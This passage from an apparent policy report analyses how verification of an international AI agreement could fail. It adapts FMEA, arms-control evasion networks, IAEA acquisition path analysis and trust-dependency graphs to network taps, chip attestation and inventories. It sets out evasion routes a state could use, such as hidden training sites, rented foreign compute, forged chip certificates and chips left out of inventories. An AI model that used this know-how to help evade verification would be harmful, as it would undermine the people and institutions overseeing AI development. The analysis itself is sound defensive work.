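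*A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) lists further defects. The scale runs from 1 to 1,000, but 88 per cent of those numbers cannot occur, and up to 24 combinations of scores can produce the same number. The effect of a small change also varies. One extra point of severity adds 64 to the result if occurrence and detection are both 8, but only 1 if both are 1.

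IEC 60812 now includes the alternative of adding the scores. This makes sense if each step on a scale stands for the same multiple, such as a tenfold increase, because adding such scores is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent. The seal would then score 17 and the power supply 14. But sums can only range from 3 to 30, and up to 75 combinations of scores share a total. Ciani and colleagues conclude that none of the alternatives they compared removes all the defects without introducing others.

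The 2019 car-industry handbook replaced the risk priority number with action priority tables, which assign each combination of scores a high, medium or low priority. According to *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a guide by the software firm Relyence, the tables give the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. For a high-priority failure, the team must either recommend an action or document why the existing controls are good enough. The priority applies to the action and does not measure risk. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another car-industry standard, also introduced the method.

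Action priorities avoid the faulty multiplication, but they still require all three scores. The two sides would find it difficult to agree on severity for a tap because their interests differ. A leak of model weights might be a 10 for the prover and a 3 for the verifier, and they might reverse those scores for a missed violation. Averaging the scores would hide the disagreement, so a joint analysis would do better to keep a severity column for each side.

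### Deliberate failures

Occurrence is even harder to score. Older car-industry manuals tied it to the rate of failure; in an example from Quality Digest (2020), a failure with a likelihood of 50 per cent or more scored 10. A manufacturer can estimate such rates from tests and repair records, but a seal that almost never fails by accident may fail every time someone tries to defeat it. Its low occurrence score would push it down the priority list, even though a prover looking for a way to cheat could exploit it.

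Some procedures would exclude such a failure from the analysis. Lindsey's (2024) *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment*, written for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, classes failures with a likelihood of 0.1 per cent or less as non-credible and rates their occurrence as 0. This rule is sensible for keeping a spacecraft analysis manageable, but an analyst who applied it to a tap could discard the attacks that a determined prover would be most likely to choose.

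Failure modes, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA) adds deliberate causes to the table. Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues, in *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, keep the ordinary rows for accidents and add rows for attacks. In these, a vulnerability takes the place of the failure's cause, and a threat mode takes the place of the failure mode. The analyst also names a threat agent, the person or group who would exploit the vulnerability. There are six threat modes:

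- spoofing, or posing as someone else
- tampering with data
- repudiation, or denying responsibility for an action
- disclosing information
- denying service
- gaining more authority than the system should allow

For the tap, the row for the weak seal would list the prover as the threat agent, tampering as the threat mode and a missed violation as the effect. The row for the hashing logic would list the verifier, information disclosure and a leak, since the verifier might have supplied a chip with a hidden function. An ordinary FMEA would have no place to record that the two sides threaten different parts of the same device.

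Schmittner and colleagues replace occurrence with the probability of an attack, which they score by adding four numbers from 1 to 3. These rate the attacker's motivation, the attacker's capabilities, how easily the attacker can reach the system over a network, and how familiar the system's technology is. They apply the method to an engine test stand, where an attacker might pose as one of the measuring devices. An insider who intercepted changes to the settings could wreck the engine, and this attack scores 8 out of 12. Sending false reports about the condition of a device might only lead to unnecessary maintenance, but it scores 9 for the same insider because it uses a public mobile network.

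Schmittner and colleagues warn that the scores rest on assumptions about attacks and are not valid numbers for a quantitative analysis. They describe an experiment in which the security firm Trend Micro put three decoy industrial systems online and recorded 39 attacks in 28 days. Such data might eventually improve estimates for factories, but none exists for AI treaty devices, which no state has yet had a reason to attack.

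The scoring would also work poorly for a tap. A state that wanted to evade an agreement would get the maximum for motivation and capabilities in every row, so half of the score would not distinguish the rows. The reachability score depends on the type of network, so a tap with a private line to the verifier would get a 2, even though the prover owns the building it is in.

A better approach is to assume that the attack happens. The Department of Defense analyzes damage from enemy weapons separately, assuming a given level of damage and assessing whether the equipment could still complete its mission. Someone analyzing a tap could likewise assume that the prover has opened the enclosure, trace the consequences, and replace the occurrence score with a list of what the attack would require, such as access, money or the help of particular people.

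### One failure at a time

FMEA considers each failure on its own, assuming everything else works. Schmittner and colleagues acknowledge that their version shares this limit and could overlook attacks with several stages. Their own example may include one, in which an attacker posing as a measuring device could capture a user's login details. They rate the severity as "insignificant" because it causes no immediate danger, but note that it could be the first step in a further attack.

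According to nacicankaya, to hide a secret workload from a set of taps, a prover would have to get instructions into the data centre, run the work without leaving signs in the internal traffic, and get the results out. A table with a row for each step might show no unwanted outcome in any row, because each step achieves nothing without the others. A fault tree would put the three steps together under an AND gate.

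Adding rows for combinations quickly becomes impractical. A device with 12 failure modes has 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, and a device with 300 failure modes has 44,850 pairs.

This limit matters most where a designer has added a backup. Suppose the engineers respond to the row on skipped messages by fitting two hashing chips and a comparator that raises an alarm if their outputs differ. In the revised table, either chip can fail harmlessly, because the other still records the message and the comparator reports the difference. The comparator gets its own row, and the hashing chips no longer look like a single point of failure.

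However, if both chips came from the same supplier with the same flaw, they would skip the same messages and the comparator would find no mismatch. The table omits this failure because it lists the chips but not the supplier. The analyst can correct this by adding the supplier as an item, with a flawed design as the failure mode and a missed violation as the outcome. The action might be to buy the chips from two makers, and nacicankaya suggests separate supply chains as one possible defence.

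One flawed design could also affect many taps at once. By nacicankaya's figures, monitoring the storage traffic of 256 AI chips would take three to six programmable chips. Monitoring a world stock equivalent to about 15 million NVIDIA H100s would then take roughly 180,000 to 350,000 programmable chips. If these all had the same design, an FMEA of one tap would be accurate for every tap but would not show that they could all fail together.

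Engineers usually look for such failures in a separate step. Lindsey distinguishes common-cause failures, which arise from sources such as vibration, radiation or poor workmanship, from common-mode failures, which are inherent in a design and can occur in every identical copy. The handbook adds a table of common-cause susceptibility to the ordinary FMEA. VDA QMC's (2025) guide to methods for the car industry also lists common cause analysis separately from FMEA.

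Even a table that includes suppliers may omit something that two chip makers share, such as a licensed circuit design or a testing laboratory. The analyst can add a row for the laboratory only after finding out that both makers use it. Teams that know different things about a device may also produce different tables for it.

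## Mapping routes to a violation: treaty evasion networks and IAEA acquisition path analysis

An FMEA traces the effects of a single part failing, but a state that breaks a treaty usually has to complete several tasks in a row without the verifier noticing any of them. Evasion-path analysis represents these tasks as a network in which each route is one way to break the treaty. The analyst looks for the route that the verifier is most likely to miss.

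### The Livermore method

Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, worked out such a method for arms control treaties between two states. Strait and Edmunds (1991), in *Evaluating Arms Control Treaty Verification Regimes*, divide it into five phases:

1. Decide what the evader might want. It could be complete weapons beyond the treaty's limit, or a stock of components that the state could quickly assemble after leaving the treaty. Each objective gets a weight for its value to the evader.
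2. Draw a network of all the ways to reach each objective.
3. For each step, estimate the probability that the verification measures in force there would miss it. If there are none, the probability is 1.
4. Multiply the probabilities along each path and find the path with the highest result.
5. Repeat the calculation with different verification measures, and with different values for any estimate that experts dispute.

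In their example, the evader has to make components, assemble them and deploy the weapon. It can make the components by one method (step 1) or another (step 3), and assemble them by one method (step 2) or another (step 4). There is only one way to deploy the weapon (step 5), so the evader has four possible paths. The path through steps 1, 2 and 5 has a 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 probability of going undetected. The evader's best path is through steps 3, 2 and 5, where the probability is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.567. The verifier therefore has about a 43 per cent chance of catching an evader who takes the best path.

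An analyst can also draw the network as a fault tree with treaty evasion as the top event. Each minimal cut set is then one evasion strategy. Strait and Edmunds prefer the tree when the steps have many complicated logical connections. They advise leaving even impractical paths in the model, because the calculation will give them low scores, and an analyst who removes paths by hand may remove an important one.

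Strait and Edmunds call the probabilities "by nature subjective judgments" and recommend running the calculation separately for each opinion where experts disagree. If the same path ranks first every time, the disagreement doesn't matter much. If not, the analysts should investigate the disagreement or report both answers.

Strait and Edmunds also warn that analysts may multiply the miss probabilities of several measures covering the same step only if the measures are independent. They do not give this warning about multiplying along a path, where the same problem can occur. Suppose one satellite monitors both assembly and deployment. An evader who knows when it passes overhead can hide both steps, so success at one makes success at the other more likely. If the evader's chances of success at the three steps of the best path are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9, the true chance of completing the path could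 be anywhere between 0.5, if the verifier never detects more than one of the steps, and 0.7, if anyone who gets past assembly gets past everything. For the path through steps 1, 2 and 5, the range is 0.4 to 0.7. These ranges overlap enough that a shared dependency could reverse the ranking.

### The IAEA's version

For about 20 years, IAEA inspectors mainly checked declared nuclear material at declared facilities, one facility at a time. In 1991 it emerged that they had missed a secret weapons programme elsewhere in Iraq. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, describes the agency's response in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. The agency began to evaluate each state's nuclear activities as a whole. Later it also began to write a State-level approach for each state, an internal document that sets out what inspectors need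 to be able to detect there and which measures they will use. According to the IAEA's *Development of a Safeguards approach*, 133 states had one by the end of 2022.

To write this document, IAEA staff carry out an acquisition path analysis. They start from the agency's physical model, which describes the materials and processes that can lead from uranium ore to weapons-usable material, and the signs each process may leave. They then identify the technically plausible paths, meaning those by which the state could obtain roughly enough material for one bomb within five years. The analysis does not cover turning that material into a weapon.

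The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives the example of a state that has declared a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. One path to plutonium has four steps, and the IAEA sets a technical objective to detect each step. Each technical objective serves one of three general objectives, which are the same for all states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

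| Step on the path | General objective |
|---|---|
| Divert uranium from the declared conversion plant | Detect diversion of declared material |
| Make the uranium into targets for a reactor at an undeclared site | Detect undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state |
| Irradiate the targets in the declared research reactor | Detect undeclared production at declared facilities |
| Separate the plutonium from the targets at an undeclared site | Detect undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state |

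The last two rows resemble two of the subgoals Baker and colleagues set for AI. Misuse of the reactor corresponds to hidden use of a known cluster, and the secret separation plant corresponds to a hidden cluster.

Before the State-level approach, inspectors followed the Safeguards Criteria, a list of activities for each type of facility. Analysts had used path analysis to write the list in the 1980s, but they did not record the purpose of each activity. The IAEA acknowledges that inspectors concentrated on completing the list as a result. With technical objectives, each check is recorded together with the reason for it.

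Since an evader must complete every step, inspectors can expose a path by detecting any one of them, which lets the IAEA save effort. Rockwood explains that if the IAEA is satisfied that a state has no undeclared plant for separating plutonium, it can inspect a power reactor that uses low-enriched uranium once a year instead of four times. The safety of the lighter inspections then depends on the judgement about the separation plant, so a mistake in that judgement would weaken the checks on two steps at once.

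The United States and China, the two states most likely to lead an AI agreement, have never been subjects of a full acquisition path analysis. Like the other three recognised nuclear-weapon states, they have voluntary agreements that cover only selected facilities. The IAEA planned a narrower "diversion path analysis" for these agreements, an analysis of how someone could remove material from a particular plant.

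### Ranking the paths

The IAEA has relied largely on expert judgement to rank paths. A group centred on Forschungszentrum Jülich in Germany proposed a formal method whose results anyone with the same inputs could reproduce. In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues draw the physical model as a graph in which the points are forms of nuclear material and the lines are processes that turn one form into another. A state can move along a line by diverting material from a declared facility, misusing a declared facility, importing material secretly or using a hidden facility. The analyst deletes the lines for misusing an enrichment plant if the state has none, but always keeps the lines for hidden facilities.

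Experts grade each line from 0 (very attractive) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost, and the method averages the grades. A program then lists every path and adds the averages along each one, so a low total means an attractive path. Because the grades are ranks, averaging and adding them has a similar flaw to multiplying the scores in an FMEA.

The method then treats the state and the inspectors as players in a game. Let *d* be the value to the state of completing a path, *b* the harm it suffers if inspectors catch it, and β the probability that they miss it. Cheating does not pay if

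*d*β ≤ *b*(1 − β)

which means that the inspectors need a detection probability of at least *d*/(*d* + *b*). The researchers give the most attractive path a *d* of 1, and reduce *d* for other paths in proportion to their totals. In later work they set *b* at 1/9, because this yields a detection probability of 90 per cent for the most attractive path, the level that the IAEA has considered sufficient at sensitive declared facilities.

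For a hypothetical state with a large civil nuclear industry, the program found 2,060 paths. The most attractive had just one step, the secret import of uranium already fit for a weapon, with a total of 2.33. A path with a total of 3 needed a detection probability of 88 per cent, and one with a total of 12 needed 64 per cent. These targets depend heavily on *b*. A value of 1/9 means the state judges the gain from success to be nine times the loss from exposure. If it judged the gain to be 99 times the loss, as it might if it expected a decisive military advantage, the target for the most attractive path would rise to 99 per cent.

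Like the Livermore method, this one multiplies the probabilities of a miss along each path, as if the inspectors' chances at each step were independent. It also needs a probability for steps that take place at undeclared sites, which Listner and colleagues call an unsolved problem. A hidden plant could be anywhere in the country, and it isn't clear which signs would give it away. They suggest four ways to produce a number:

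- Borrow the 90 per cent figure from declared facilities, and scale it down if inspectors use only some of the available measures. This is simple, but nobody can validate the result.
- Use Bayes' theorem to update the probability of a hidden plant as information arrives. The analyst needs a starting probability, and treating all states equally would require the same one for each, which Listner and colleagues admit hardly reflects reality.
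- Count how many past violations inspectors caught and missed. There are few cases, and the count omits any violation that nobody has ever discovered.
- Estimate the errors at each stage of intelligence work, from planning and collection to processing, analysis and reporting. If each of these five stages independently loses 10 per cent of the evidence, the whole process misses 41 per cent of violations.

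Listner and colleagues want numbers, even rough ones, because managers can measure the benefit of inspecting declared plants and otherwise find it hard to justify spending money on a search for hidden ones. Rockwood repeats a story about the temptation to concentrate on declared plants, told by Hans Blix, who led the IAEA at the time of the Iraqi discovery. In the story, a man looks for his lost key under a street lamp, even though he dropped it elsewhere, because it's easier to look there.

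Others have applied the approach beyond routine nuclear inspections. Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues (2016) used the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a case study in *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. *A strategic model for state compliance verification* (2016) extends the approach to arms control in general, including treaties that limit "some other military capability".

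### Objections about bias

An analysis tailored to each state leads inspectors to treat states differently, and in 2012 several governments objected. Rockwood reports that they feared the agency would make political and subjective judgements, that it had not defined important terms, and that its staff were proceeding without member states' approval. Russia was the most active critic, although as a nuclear-weapon state it did not have a comprehensive agreement itself. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), Russia also asked whether using information from third parties would bias the system.

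In its 2014 document, the IAEA replied that path analysis covers only what a state could do and involves no judgement about what it intends. The agency would base differences in how it treated states only on a closed list of six factors, such as the type of agreement and the state's nuclear capabilities, and would apply the same procedures to all states with the same type of agreement. It would consult each state while writing the approach for that state. Most information would still come from the states and the agency's own inspections, and staff would check anything a third party supplied.

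The point about intentions is sound, because listing technically possible routes does not mean accusing a state of planning to use them. The six factors are harder to defend as purely objective. One is the nature and scope of the state's cooperation with the IAEA, which two fair-minded analysts could judge differently, just as they could draw different networks from the same facts.

The reply did not settle the argument. NTI's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020), from a dialogue between US and Russian experts, reports continuing concern about subjective criteria and calls for measurable targets. The IAEA had started a project in 2019 to improve consistency. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes a software tool from that project, which leads every evaluation team through the analysis in the same way, sets a target for detecting each step on a path, and calculates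 the minimum frequency and intensity of inspections. Standard software makes it harder to treat similar states differently without anyone noticing, but the teams still have to decide what to enter.

In an AI agreement where each side verifies the other, a rival government could be the one analyzing the paths to a violation. It would have a motive to rank them in a way that justified more access.

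### A covert training run as a network

Suppose a state wants to train and use a forbidden AI model. It must obtain chips by route *a* or route *b*, run them at a hidden site (*c*) or at a declared site alongside permitted work (*d*), and then use the model (*e*). As an illustration, let the probability that the verifier misses each step be 0.6 for *a*, 0.4 for *b*, 0.3 for *c*, 0.2 for *d* and 0.8 for *e*. The table gives the probability that each path goes undetected, first with these figures and then after two possible improvements in verification.

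| Path | Original figures | *a* cut to 0.2 | *e* cut to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *c*, *e* | 0.144 | 0.048 | 0.072 |
| *a*, *d*, *e* | 0.096 | 0.032 | 0.048 |
| *b*, *c*, *e* | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.048 |
| *b*, *d*, *e* | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.032 |

The evader's best path is initially *a*, *c*, *e*, with a 0.144 probability of success. If the verifier watches route *a* more closely and cuts its probability to 0.2, that path falls to 0.048, but the evader will switch to route *b*, which gives it 0.096. Cutting *a* to 0.4 would have the same effect, and even closing it completely would achieve no more. Halving *e* reduces the evader's best probability further, to 0.072, because the evader can't avoid that step.

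A step that lies on every path, such as *e*, is a choke point, and a verifier who can watch it well does not need to cover every alternative elsewhere. But it may be hard to watch. A state that used its model only inside its own agencies would give outsiders little to observe, which is why the example assigns *e* such a high chance of a miss. The verifier may find it easier to tighten monitoring of both *a* and *b*, since the evader has to use one or the other.

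An element that every verification layer depends on helps the evader instead. Suppose again that a single office receives all the findings and has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt. If it is corrupt, any path will succeed. The evader's chance on its best path rises from 0.144 to 0.95 × 0.144 + 0.05 = 0.187. If the verifier then halves *e*, the chance falls only to 0.118, compared with 0.072 if there were no risk of corruption.

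The office does not appear in the network, because the network contains the evader's tasks, not what the verifier relies on. An analyst could find every path, estimate every probability correctly and still overlook the office. Choke points can make this danger worse. If a verifier moved all its resources to *e* and gave the work to one team with one kind of sensor, that team would become a single point of failure.

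### How far the nuclear analogy holds

If a state uses declared chips for a forbidden run, the chips are still in their racks afterwards, whereas diverting uranium from a declared plant leaves a shortfall that inspectors may notice when they measure the stock. If a run needed 10,000 chips for 90 days, a state with 100,000 declared chips could complete it with about 2.5 per cent of their capacity over a year. In this respect chips resemble the research reactor in the IAEA's example, which a state can misuse and then return to permitted work. To detect step *d*, a verifier would need records of how the prover used its chips, not just an accurate count of them.

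The IAEA can define a plausible path by the amount of material it yields because physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs. The amount of computing needed for a given AI capability, however, falls as developers find better algorithms. If it halved every year, a run that once took 10,000 chips would take 1,250 after three years. Steps *c* and *d* would become easier to hide, and a path that analysts had dismissed as beyond a state's means could become practical without the state acquiring more chips. The verifier would have to revise its probabilities and perhaps add new sites to the network.

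Evasion routes that cross borders are harder to analyse. A comprehensive safeguards agreement applies to nuclear material within a state's territory or under its control, so the IAEA can analyse one state at a time. But a state could rent computing in another country without obtaining chips or running a site of its own. Suppose that the verifier would miss such a rental with a probability of only 0.2. The path through the rental and step *e* would have a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is higher than that of the original best path because the evader skips a step at which the verifier could have caught it. The secret import of finished material ranked first for Listner's hypothetical state for a similar reason. To cover rentals, the analyst would have to draw one network for many countries, and the verifier would come to depend on what cloud companies know and report about their customers.

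Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, makes the most detailed comparison between the agency's working methods and possible AI equivalents. Krawec assessed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, asking how technically difficult each would be for AI, whether it would need international cooperation, who would support it and how soon it could start. Three of them illustrate the range:

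- A database of public information, such as news reports, research papers and chip shipments, rates as highly feasible because independent researchers could build one without any government's consent.
- Voluntary reporting by AI developers rates as moderately feasible, since companies already publish some information about their models.
- A compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre has low feasibility for now, because it would need an international body with the power to demand one.

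Krawec does not discuss acquisition path analysis. The three tools collect information, while path analysis helps inspectors decide which information they need. For the covert training run, a hardware inventory could help reveal chips obtained by routes *a* and *b* but would do little to reveal a hidden use at a declared site.

Krawec also recommends that AI verification follow the IAEA in comparing information from open sources, voluntary disclosures, and measurements or inspections by third parties. The first two may share a source, because the proposed database would include companies' own announcements and the voluntary reports would come from the same companies. If a developer left a training run out of both, the two would agree, and only the inspections could reveal the omission.

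## Trust-dependency graphs: who and what each layer relies on

Unlike evasion-path analysis, which maps the evader's tasks, a trust-dependency graph maps the keys, suppliers, people, software, sites and declarations that the verifier relies on. Each is a node, or point, on the graph, and an arrow from one node to another means the first relies on the second. If a network tap signs its reports, an arrow runs from the reports to the signing key, and another from the key to the official who keeps it. If the same official also keeps the key for the power sensors, the arrows from both layers lead to the same node.

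A node that relies on several others also needs a condition stating how many of them must hold. An AND condition requires all of them, an OR condition requires at least one, and a *k*-of-*n* condition requires at least *k* of the *n*. A chip's report relies on the chip's key AND its firmware, because a fault in either could make the report false. A verifier who can confirm a building's location by satellite OR by a visit needs only one of them to work.

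### Compromise and loss

A node can fail because someone corrupts it or because it stops working. The analyst has to examine these failures separately because they can occur under different conditions.

Suppose seven people hold shares of a signing key, and any three of them can sign together. Three corrupt holders could forge a signature, so the signatures are trustworthy only while at least five holders are honest. The key becomes unusable if five holders can't take part, because only two remain. In general, *k* corrupt holders can misuse a *k*-of-*n* key, and the key becomes unusable when *n* − *k* + 1 holders can't take part.

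The table compares five rules for seven holders. One illustrative calculation gives each holder a 0.1 probability of being corrupt, and another gives each a 0.1 probability of being unavailable.

| Holders needed to sign | Corrupt holders needed to forge | Losses needed to disable | Probability of forgery | Probability of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 1 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.0000001 |
| 3 of 7 | 3 | 5 | 0.026 | 0.0002 |
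| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 | 0.0002 | 0.026 |
| 7 of 7 | 7 | 1 | 0.0000001 | 0.52 |

A holder who refuses to sign has the same effect as one who is unavailable. If one government controlled three of the seven holders, it could forge signatures under the 3-of-7 rule and block them under the 5-of-7 rule. Under the 4-of-7 rule it could do neither without help. The probabilities are valid only if the holders fail independently, which would be unlikely for colleagues in the same office.

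### Building and testing the graph

The analyst can proceed as follows:

1. List what each layer claims to establish, such as "these chips ran only the declared work".
2. Ask what must be true for each claim to hold. Add a node for every answer, with an arrow to it, and record the AND, OR or *k*-of-*n* condition.
3. Ask the same question about each new node. Stop at anything that the verifier has inspected or has decided to assume, and label it accordingly.
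4. Merge nodes that stand for the same thing.
5. Fail each node in turn. Any node whose condition no longer holds fails as well, and so on up to the claims.
6. Repeat the test with pairs of nodes.

Merging can be difficult because two teams may use different names for the same supplier, or may not know that their devices contain the same part. Component lists can help.

A graph with 60 nodes needs 60 single tests, 1,770 tests of pairs and 34,220 tests of groups of three. A computer can run these tests quickly, but someone has to judge whether each damaging combination could occur. The analyst can shorten the list by leaving out any node that is already a single point of failure, because every pair containing it would also fail. If there were ten such nodes, 1,225 pairs would remain.

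The analyst can convert the graph into a fault tree by reversing its conditions, so that it shows what must fail instead of what must hold. The analyst starts from the claim whose failure is the top event and follows the arrows down. An AND condition becomes an OR gate, because the failure of one support is enough. An OR condition becomes an AND gate, and a *k*-of-*n* condition becomes a gate that needs *n* − *k* + 1 failures. If a node can also fail by itself, the analyst adds that failure as a basic event under an OR gate.

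In the earlier example of three layers with one signing key, the verifier catches the hidden run if the chip attestation OR the tap OR the sensor works. Each of these relies on the key AND on the absence of its own weakness. Reversing the conditions gives the equation from before:

T = (K + F)·(K + N)·(K + S)

The key appears three times in the tree but only once in the graph, where three arrows lead to it. Unlike a tree, a graph can include the loop between a chip and a tap that are each trusted on the other's evidence. If nothing else supports them, step 3 never reaches anything that the verifier has inspected or assumed, so the analyst can see that trust in the pair has no outside basis.

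### Roles in remote attestation

Remote attestation is central to the on-chip verification layer. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published a general description of it as RFC 9334. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, divide the work into roles, of which five matter here:

- The attester is the device. It produces evidence, such as signed measurements of its firmware. A measurement is usually a hash.
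- The endorser vouches for the device's ability to produce reliable evidence, for instance by issuing a certificate for its key. This is typically the manufacturer.
- The reference value provider supplies the measurements that an acceptable device should report. This is also typically the manufacturer.
- The verifier compares the evidence with the reference values and signs a result.
- The relying party uses the result to make a decision.

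The RATS verifier may be software or an online service. The verifier of an AI agreement would usually be the relying party, and might leave the comparison to a RATS verifier that someone else runs. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the relying party then needs to trust only one entity directly instead of many. This is convenient, but it puts a single node on the graph between the agreement's verifier and every chip.

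One organisation can fill several roles. Birkholz and colleagues tell designers to check that their security assumptions still hold when roles are combined, but treat the details of that check as out of scope. One way to do the check is to merge the nodes for roles held by the same organisation, then fail each node in turn.

The treaty verifier also needs to know that a report is recent, because one from before a forbidden run would be misleading. The device could add a timestamp, but this makes its clock another dependency. Alternatively, the RATS verifier could send an unpredictable number for the device to sign with its report, so the device doesn't need a trustworthy clock. A third option is for a central distributor to regularly send a new identifier to all participants. This reduces how much information each RATS verifier has to store, but every device then relies on the same distributor,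 and an attacker who interfered with it could make old evidence look fresh.

### One report, traced to its roots

Suppose a treaty verifier wants to know whether an NVIDIA AI chip is running acceptable firmware. The chip signs its report with a private key that the manufacturer built into it. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* calls this key the foundation of the attestation chain.

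The signature shows only that somebody's key signed the report. A certificate links that key to a genuine chip, and NVIDIA runs the certificate system for its own devices. In protected mode, the chip runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and part of that firmware assembles the report.

Someone then has to compare the measurements with the correct, or "golden", ones. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, one NVIDIA service hosts the golden measurements, another compares the evidence with them and signs the result, and a third reports whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates involved. The table shows each node's RATS role and what happens if it is compromised or lost.

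| Node | RATS role | Who controls it | Effect of compromise | Effect of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip's signing key | Attester | NVIDIA supplies it; the prover holds the chip | False reports from one chip | That chip cannot report |
| Certificate authority | Endorser | NVIDIA | False reports from chips that do not exist | New chips cannot join |
| Firmware signing key | No separate role | NVIDIA | Chips accept altered firmware | NVIDIA cannot repair known flaws |
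| Reference values | Reference value provider | NVIDIA | Altered firmware passes, or genuine firmware fails | No basis for judging new versions |
| Remote attestation service | Verifier | NVIDIA | Any report can pass or fail | No results |
| Revocation service | No separate role | NVIDIA | Stolen keys pass, or sound chips fail | Verifier must accept reports unchecked or reject them |
| Rules for accepting results | Relying party | Treaty verifier | Verifier draws the wrong conclusion | No decision |

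NVIDIA controls or supplies every node but the last. Some of these nodes look like separate safeguards until the analyst merges them. For example, altered firmware would normally need a valid signature to start and a matching reference value to pass the comparison. If two independent organisations issued these, each could check the other, but NVIDIA issues both. An IETF wiki page likewise lists one NVIDIA service as the source of both endorsements and reference values.

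Once merged into one node, NVIDIA is a single point of failure for the attestation layer. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that whoever can certify a chip's key could in principle produce valid reports without having a chip. TEEs are trusted execution environments, the protected areas of a processor that attestation verifies. Gloria Z considers it probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on vendors headquartered in one country. NVIDIA also depends on other companies. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a supply chain in which a few companies dominate chip design, manufacturing and factory equipment, most of them in countries allied with the United States.

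The risk of leaking secrets needs its own dependency graph. NVIDIA collects the network address and unique identity of each chip that uses its remote attestation service. A prover that wants to hide the number and location of its chips from a foreign company might object to this, even if the service never makes a mistake.

### Alternatives that keep the same root

The treaty verifier could run the comparison itself, but NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the local software still uses the company's reference values and revocation service. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes another option, in which copies of this information are stored on the customer's premises under an agreement with NVIDIA. The copies would protect the verifier against an interruption in service, but not against false reference values, because the copies also come from NVIDIA.

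Adding another company does not necessarily help either. Intel (2026) offers a service that attests an Intel processor together with the NVIDIA chips attached to it, and says the arrangement has "two independent verifiers". Intel's service checks the processor, but it normally forwards the chips' evidence to NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel's returns no result. Intel can also check the chips with local software, but that software still relies on NVIDIA for reference values and certificate status.

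The combined result therefore relies on both Intel and NVIDIA. If each company's service were independently unavailable 1 per cent of the time, the combined result would be unavailable about 2 per cent of the time. The reference values also have to stay valid. In a sample report that Intel publishes, the certificates behind these values expire in late 2027, so the verifier would depend on NVIDIA to renew the certificates.

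NVIDIA's system also depends on the processor, which it uses to establish trust in the AI chip. Research from 2025 and 2026 showed that when a processor's hardware root fails, attestations that rely on it can no longer be trusted (covered by SecurityWeek and Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). In one case, these included the attestations of attached AI chips. Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 findings by saying that their products' protections don't cover attacks requiring physical access. The 2026 flaw required no physical access, and AMD issued firmware updates for it.

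Excluding physical attacks may be reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the provider to guard its buildings. In an AI agreement, the prover owns the building, and Gloria Z counts both physical attacks and vendor collusion among the threats a treaty has to consider.

Birkholz and colleagues describe how a RATS verifier can store the keys of particular chips instead of trusting every chip that a manufacturer certifies. Inspectors could record these keys when they first examined a data centre, and the verifier would then reject a false certificate for a nonexistent chip. The drawback is that a site with 100,000 chips would need 100,000 entries.

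A manufacturer that generated the keys outside the chips could still have kept copies. Generating each key inside its chip reduces this risk, as long as nobody substitutes another key before the manufacturer certifies it. If the factory installs keys from outside, it has to protect them with other keys, which someone must already have installed securely. Birkholz and colleagues call this a recursive problem, and note that manufacturers commonly combine cryptography with physical security, which can be as simple as locked doors. The trace then ends at the factory, which the verifier has to inspect or assume is secure.

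Gloria Z considers reliance on hardware vendors for chip keys the biggest unanswered question about these systems, and suggests using more keys so that trust does not depend on one party. If a report needed certificates from two separate companies, forging them would take two corrupt companies. But either company could stop the reports by withdrawing its certificate.

### Declarations as shared dependencies

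Several layers may check their readings against the same declaration. Gloria Z describes a log in which a data centre states which model a server ran, on what data and when, with hashes in place of private contents. Analysts could compare this log with network traffic and power use, and re-run some of the declared work. They would also need an inventory of the chips to know which devices should be reporting.

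All these checks apply to a false entry in the log, so to succeed, the prover would have to invent work that matched the traffic, the power readings and the re-run. An omission from the inventory can be more damaging because the verifier uses the inventory to decide where to look. It will not request an attestation from a chip it does not know exists, or tap that chip's cable.

Suppose a data centre has attestation, taps and power sensors, any of which would normally expose a hidden run. The taps and sensors cover only the equipment in the inventory. Failing four nodes in turn gives these results:

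| What fails | Attestation | Network taps | Power sensors | Does the verifier miss the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker certifies false keys | Fails | Works | Works | No |
| Tap supplier is corrupt | Works | Fails | Works | No |
| Log describes the work falsely | Works | Works | Works | No |
| Inventory leaves out the chips used | Fails | Fails | Fails | Yes |

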